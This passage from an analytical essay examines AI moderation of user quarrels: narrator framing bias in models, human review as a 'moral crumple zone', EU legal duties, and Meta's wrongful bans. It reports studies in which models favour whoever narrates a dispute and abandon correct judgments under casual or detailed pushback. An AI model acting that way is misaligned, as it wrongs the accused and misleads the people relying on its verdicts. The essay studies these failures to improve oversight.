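A moderator who adds nothing to the verdict may still be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), whose work Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a nominal reviewer absorbs the blame for a system's failure and protects the people who designed the system and chose to use it.

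Green illustrates the problem with a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it.

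The forum could treat its volunteers the same way. If one of them confirms Odile's suspension, the owner can tell her that a human moderator made the decision. But the volunteer did not write the prompt, choose to call Ruud "Me" or decide how many cases to put in the queue. By the argument from responsibility, the owner is more responsible than the volunteer.

Green adds that human oversight would reduce the accountability of leaders even if it worked. But a forum could avoid this by publicly holding the owner answerable for the system and the moderator for individual judgments. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to seek public approval before using it. A forum that followed this advice would have to test its moderators as well as its model.

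### What would make a review independent

A second judgment is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a model and a moderator each blame the wrong person in 20 percent of two-person quarrels. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68 percent of the quarrels, and only about 6 percent of those verdicts will be wrong. The forum can give the other 32 percent to a second moderator. But if both believe whoever tells the story, or the moderator copies the model, they may agree every time and still be wrong in 20 percent of cases, so the forum could not use their agreement to judge whether a verdict is right.

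The most direct way for a moderator to learn what a complaint left out is to read the original exchange. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar arrangement in fact-checking, using claims the model was unsure about. Some raters saw search results and the evidence, but not the model's overall judgment. When the model was right, 79.3 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without this help. When the model was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent. No other form of help in the study raised accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. None of this research compares moderators who read a whole thread with moderators who read only one party's complaint.

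The moderator should also reach a verdict before seeing the model's. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm's advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance. On the forum, a moderator could first record who attacked whom, whether anyone provoked the attack and who behaved worse. This would take up some of the time that the model saves, and its benefit for disputes is untested.

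Hearing Odile would bring in facts that neither the thread nor Ruud's complaint contains. The closest evidence comes from the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, which found an advantage for two-sided arguments, but an AI wrote both sides and no accused person replied. *Power Echoes* shows that wording can still sway a judge who has both accounts. The moderator also has to take the reply seriously. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) studied people who write notes correcting misleading posts, and found that the benefit of AI feedback depended on its type and on how much the writers engaged with it. No one has tested whether a reply from the accused corrects a verdict that framing has distorted.

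Careful review takes time. When the advice was right, participants in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues typically spent about three minutes 24 seconds on a post with a single recommendation and three minutes 56 seconds on one with arguments on both sides. Few platforms could spend that long on every case. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated people reviewing posts that an AI had flagged, and found that platforms report too few staff for high rates of moderation. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Research reviewed by Li, Tu and colleagues found that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. No one has measured how many extra minutes it takes to reduce a framing effect, and longer reviews would also expose moderators to more of the material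 that can harm them.

Finally, the moderator needs the power to overturn the verdict, because a review without it cannot help Odile. However, the American detention decisions show that having this power does not ensure that people use it well. The effort required to disagree also matters. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. The forum could ask for a written reason whether or not the moderator agrees with the model, but there is no evidence yet that this would make blame verdicts more accurate.

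### The missing experiment

To find out whether human review corrects narrator bias, researchers would have to give people and models the same disputes, told by each party in turn. Three papers cover parts of this design, but none swapped the narrator. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares how people and models reason about moderation dilemmas. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which the same participants judged conversations with no help, with only a machine label, and with short explanations. *Power Echoes* varied the wording of disputes for people with and without advice.

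The experiment needs three groups, and a fourth would test whether the order of review matters.

| Group | What it receives | What its verdicts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | Both versions of every quarrel | How far the models favour the narrator |
| People alone | One version of each quarrel | Whether people are steadier |
| People shown a verdict | One version, with the model's verdict on that version | Whether review removes the bias or passes it on |
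| People who judge first | The same, but the verdict appears after they have recorded their own | Whether hiding the verdict helps |

The people who see a verdict should get the one the model actually gave, even when it is wrong. The researchers would need at least two models, one that strongly favours narrators, as Llama-3.1-8B did, and one that barely does. To set a standard for accuracy, a separate panel of moderators could read the full threads with neutral names and agree on who behaved worse.

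The participants should be working moderators. In the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and in the war crimes experiment, students responded differently from judges. Another group could receive the accused person's reply, to test whether hearing from the accused helps more than adding a second reader.

The experiment would be affordable. If about 65 percent of verdicts blame the attacker, each group needs roughly 1,950 verdicts on each of the two versions to measure the gap between narrators to within three percentage points. If each moderator judges 40 quarrels, that takes about 100 moderators per group. The experiment would actually need somewhat more moderators, because verdicts by the same person or on the same quarrel are not fully independent.

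If the gap were three points for people working without Llama's verdicts but 20 for people shown them, the forum should hide the verdict until the moderator has decided. If the gap were 20 points for both groups, hiding the verdict would achieve little, and the forum would do better to spend its money on hearing the accused or on a steadier model.

The researchers should also record which verdicts the reviewers overturn. If reviewers overturned 30 percent of the verdicts that changed with the narrator and 30 percent of those that stayed the same, they would be disagreeing with the model without detecting its bias.

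## What the law requires and what happens when human review is missing

European Union law lets a platform suspend Odile on a model's verdict alone, but if she complains, all but small platforms must involve a person in reviewing the complaint. Most of the relevant duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms moderate, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts important decisions made solely by machines. Neither requires verdicts to stay the same when only the narrative framing changes.

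### Reasons for the decision, a person for the complaint

Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must give the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, the law or term it relies on and the ways to contest the decision. Where applicable, it must also describe the use of automated means, including whether software detected the content.

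The forum could satisfy this last requirement by telling Odile that a language model found her message and decided on the suspension. Article 17 does not require a human decision. It also does not clearly require the forum to disclose the prompt, so Odile might never learn that the transcript called Ruud "Me".

Article 20 requires human involvement in handling complaints. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must give them a reasoned answer. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The platform clearly complies if a moderator reads the thread and Odile's complaint before deciding. It probably does not comply if a model rejects thousands of complaints while a manager watches the totals, because each decision is still made by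 automated means alone.

The difficult case is a moderator who confirms the model's recommendation after a few seconds. The article sets no minimum time or standard of independence, and the research Green reviewed gives little reason to expect such a moderator to catch the model's mistakes.

People who report illegal content can also use the complaint system if the platform dismisses their notice. This partly helps people in Ruud's position, who have no penalty to appeal. But the DSA's formal notices concern illegal content, so a report that someone broke a forum's own rule on personal attacks may not qualify.

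Article 20 exempts micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. If the gardening forum falls within the DSA, it probably has to give Odile a statement of reasons but not a human decision on her complaint. Larger services must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The very largest must break these down by official EU language.

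### Automated decisions with serious effects

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike Article 20 of the DSA, it applies to the original decision and has no exemption for small companies.

The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A platform that claims automated bans are necessary for its contract with users must therefore still have a person intervene when a user requests it.

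Odile's thirty-day suspension from a gardening forum may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The permanent loss of an account that provides someone's income is a much stronger case. The article may still apply when a human nominally makes the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a model's "yes" could count as the decision if moderators almost always follow it.

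In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Its draft would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken the argument that a platform doesn't need to automate bans because it could employ moderators. The 2016 wording remains in force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

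Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a more detailed duty of human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement but not ordinary content moderation, so moderating posts would not by itself bring the forum's model under this duty. They also include some AI tools that help courts or alternative dispute resolution bodies establish facts and apply the law, so a body that settles disputes between users and platforms might have to check whether its own tools are covered.

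| Provision | When it applies | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A service restricts content or an account | None, but it must disclose automated means |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | A user complains to a platform that is not a micro or small enterprise | Qualified staff supervise the decision, which cannot be solely automated |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | On request, if the company relies on a contract or consent |
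| AI Act, Article 14 | The system is on the high-risk list | Oversight by people, but ordinary moderation is not on the list |

### Mekić v X

The Amsterdam District Court applied both the DSA and the GDPR in two judgments of July 2024. The claimant was Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher with a paid subscription to X. In October 2023 he posted about the European Commission's proposed law against child sexual abuse material. X then made his account harder to find in searches without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. When he asked for an explanation, X sent only general replies. X later traced the restriction to automated systems that had linked his post to its policy on child sexual exploitation, and lifted the restriction.

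In the judgment on the DSA and the contract, the court found that X had failed to give Mekić the specific reasons that Article 17 requires. It also found that X had not offered him a point of contact that did not rely solely on automated tools, as Article 12 requires. The court held that X could not rely on a term that let it limit access to the service at any time and for any reason, because the term was unfair to a consumer.

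The other judgment concerned Mekić's personal data. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 and found that it affected him significantly because he used the account for work. X had to give him meaningful information about how it reached the decision.

The case shows that a penalty much milder than a ban can fall under Article 22. It also shows how hard these rights are for users to enforce, because Mekić had to discover a restriction that X had not disclosed and then go to court. A district court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, so another court could take a narrower view of what counts as a significant effect.

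X's system apparently failed to distinguish a post about child abuse legislation from child abuse. This was a mistake about context, and Mekić would presumably have faced the same restriction if he had written in the third person.

### Meta gives more of the work to AI

Meta had begun to use AI in appeals before it announced a broader shift to AI enforcement. ETCentric's *Meta Combines Facebook, Instagram Support into Single Hub* quotes a December 2025 post in which Meta promised a faster appeals process with "AI assistance for eligible cases". On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on much of its enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

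Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. These tests measured how well the systems detect violations, so they are weak evidence of how well a model judges which party to a quarrel behaved worse.

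Sources conflict on whether AI or people decide appeals at Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*, writes that Meta said in March it would have AI handle them. But Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, lists the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts among the tasks that stay with people. Both could be accurate if a model screens the appeals and a person sees only some, or if a person approves the model's recommendations. Meta's posts do not resolve the conflict because they do not explain how an appeal reaches a person.

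### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" leaves open

After the New York Times investigated wrongful bans in July, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes these numbers as averages from internal tests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the tests date from after March and cover how content policies are enforced. Neither of Meta's two March posts includes the 13 percent figure.

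A relative figure does not show how often either people or Meta's systems are wrong. Mistakes could have fallen from 10 percent of decisions to 8.7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.87 percent. If the figure describes mistakes per decision, total mistakes would still rise once Meta's systems made over 15 percent more decisions than people had.

A model can also make fewer mistakes overall but more in the cases that matter most. Suppose people make 10,000 decisions, including 100 account bans, and get 10 percent of each kind wrong, for a total of 1,000 mistakes, 10 of them wrongful bans. A model that makes 870 mistakes on the same decisions achieves the promised 13 percent reduction. But if 30 of those mistakes are wrongful bans, three times as many people lose their accounts unfairly.

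Before deployment, Meta checks its systems' decisions against those of its most experienced reviewers. If it measured the 13 percent in the same way, it counted only disagreements with those reviewers as mistakes, so the figure would not reflect any bias the model shares with them.

According to heise and The Decoder, the Financial Times also found employees at Meta who complained that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that the rollout is too fast for the available checks. Meta rejects the criticism. It has also told staff to replace Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, with its own Muse Spark. Meta would have to repeat its tests after the change, and neither heise nor The Decoder specifies which model achieved the 13 percent.

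### Bans without an explanation

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Notebookcheck reports that Meta never identified the offending post. The couple appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said they could not request another review.

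The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so EU law protects them. If Meta really gave no more than the name of a policy, it seems not to have met its duty under Article 17 of the DSA to state the facts it relied on. The Hansons could also challenge Meta's reply, because the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent settlement body, and they can still go to court. Whether the refusal broke Article 20(6) depends on whether a person took part in it, which the Hansons had no way of knowing.

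Some users received an answer so fast that a careful human review seems unlikely. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost accounts that held twenty years of memories. *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots, and TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* reports that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. Lauren Anderson, who once earned more than $5,000 a month through social media, says in Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* that hackers took over her account, and that Meta disabled it within hours and rejected her appeal immediately.

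In New Zealand, the wedding photographer Stan McDowall received a notice about exploiting people for profit, which listed sex trafficking and forced labour among its examples. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) reports that he suspects the notice was prompted by his post earlier that day seeking a paid babysitter. He bought a subscription with access to a human agent, but was blocked after raising his case five times. He says Meta kept charging him for advertisements he could no longer switch off.

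These stories do not show that language models made the decisions. Roberts said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times raised with the company. A petition against wrongful bans began in May 2025, before the March announcement, and had nearly 67,000 signatures by the end of October 2026. People sign a petition or contact a reporter because they feel wronged, so neither source can provide an error rate.

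Meta has admitted one automated error. In October 2026 it disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a weekend of nationwide demonstrations. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta apologised and blamed systems that react to very high levels of activity. Meta later traced that activity mainly to the account's "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

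The Oversight Board said that No Kings should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for selected accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the mistake. That may be true, but a photographer who advertises for a babysitter is unlikely to be selected. Cross-check is close to what Levesque calls analog privilege.

### The Board upholds a ban and criticises the process

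On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account. The Board usually reviews individual posts and cannot hear appeals from people who have lost an account, but Meta referred this case as a pilot. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and others contained a sexual insult against her, an anti-gay slur against politicians, and a picture of a couple in an apparent sex act. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upholds the ban and the removal of all five posts.

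The Board first criticizes Meta for not promptly reviewing the threats against the journalist, who had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After they first escalated her complaint, Meta removed the insult and added a strike to the account. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after a second escalation. The Board notes that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. A rule that requires human review only before a ban would not have helped her.

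The delay also affected the man who had threatened her. The Board thinks earlier enforcement might have given him more opportunities to correct his behaviour. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only blocks live broadcasting, which many people never use. On Instagram, Odile would therefore have faced either a restriction she might not notice or the loss of her account.

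The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many had been accused of posting child sexual exploitation material and denied ever posting anything like it. Some said their appeals failed within moments. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal, but concludes that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the decision again with the same inputs.

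The Board wants platforms to let users give written reasons and to tell them what role automation played. It accepts that AI can make reviews more accurate, but asks platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can end an account. This is closer to selective automation than to a human decision on every serious penalty. It also depends on platforms recognising edge cases, and a model that had confidently mistaken a babysitting advertisement for forced labour might not flag the case as one.

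Some members of the Integrity Institute, a group of trust and safety professionals, had asked the Board for a stricter rule. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, proposes mandatory human review before any permanent ban of an established account run by a person. The proposal is limited to these accounts because a script can create hundreds of accounts a second and each review takes a person's time. In their view, people earn the right to a fair procedure through the effort they put into an account. The limit keeps the workload manageable but gives less protection to new users, who may be suspended just as unfairly.

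Meta welcomed the decision. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the company's promise of initial responses to the Board's recommendations. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reports that Meta gave itself two months to respond. At the end of October, New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ asked whether Meta would implement the recommendations and got no answer, according to FutureFive.

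Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and no formal recommendations to Meta, so Meta had little it was required to answer formally. Denver7 cites company updates that describe several measures as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility", but these appear to concern recommendations from earlier cases. One of those recommendations was to send appeals to a different human reviewer from the one who made the original decision. Meta replied that extending this to more of its processes could increase its operational burden.

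The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. On December 2 it announced one such case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

### One human mistake, repeated by a machine

Automation can also spread a person's mistake. In 2022, the Board decided a case about a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone with batons, which a user had posted on Facebook in September 2020 to criticize police violence. Meta removed it sixteen months later because it matched an image in one of the company's banks of prohibited material. A human reviewer had added the image by mistake, and Meta's software then removed copies wherever it found them.

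Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won. Each successful appeal restored a post, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the software could go on removing new copies. Meta had about 210 warnings that the entry was wrong, and correcting it once would have prevented further removals.

The Board recommended that Meta track how often users successfully appeal against each entry and reassess those with high error rates, so that reviews of individual cases would also help oversee the system. The gardening forum could similarly record who narrated each complaint and how often people overturned the verdict. If appeals against the narrator's version succeeded unusually often, the forum would have a reason to test its prompt.

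Hash matching applies the same decision to every copy of a stored image, while a language model may respond differently to each complaint. Errors caused by framing bias would therefore be harder to trace than the cartoon error, because they would not all involve the same image.

### An appeal is another telling

Nobody has shown that narrative framing caused any of the incidents described here. Reported explanations include hacked accounts, a spike in activity and an image in the wrong bank. The incidents are relevant to framing only because they show how hard it can be for users to correct a wrong verdict, whatever caused it.

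Suppose Odile appeals and the forum sends Ruud's complaint to the model again. If his framing produced the original verdict, it will probably produce the same one again, since the input has not changed. Letting Odile submit her own account fixes this problem, but then her framing can influence the verdict instead.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied how models respond to such challenges. They had a model answer a question and then confronted it with a competing answer from another model. Some rebuttals included the other model's full reasoning, some a shortened version and some only its answer. Others imitated a user's casual remarks, such as "Are you sure?" For comparison, they also showed models both answers at once and had them judge between the two.

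The models were more likely to endorse a competing answer when a user presented it as a follow-up than when they saw both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed the models more than formal criticism did, even when it came without justification. The experiments did not use moderation disputes, so the size of the effect on an appeal is unknown. But an appeal that continues the original exchange has the same structure as the follow-up condition, and a long, detailed appeal may succeed because of its detail even if it is wrong.

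The Wikipedia experiment suggests that an appeal could overturn many verdicts just by switching the narrator. Suppose 1,000 people report someone who attacked them, and the forum uses Llama-3.1-8B with the reporter labelled "Me". At the experiment's rates, the model would blame the attacker in 729 cases. If all those attackers appealed and the forum ran the model again with each of them as "Me", it would still blame about 428, assuming that every change favours the narrator. The other 300 or so would escape their penalties without offering new evidence.

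This does not match the complaints about Meta, whose users say their appeals are rejected almost immediately. If a model decided those appeals, there is no sign that it was too easily persuaded. It may never have received the users' reasons, which is why the Board asks platforms to let people explain themselves in writing.

Kim and Khashabi's comparison suggests a better way to use a model in an appeal. The forum could start a new exchange, leave out the earlier verdict and present Ruud's and Odile's accounts side by side under neutral names. If Article 20(6) applies, a qualified person must still supervise the decision. That person also needs both accounts and the original thread, because the model's summary would be another version of the quarrel.
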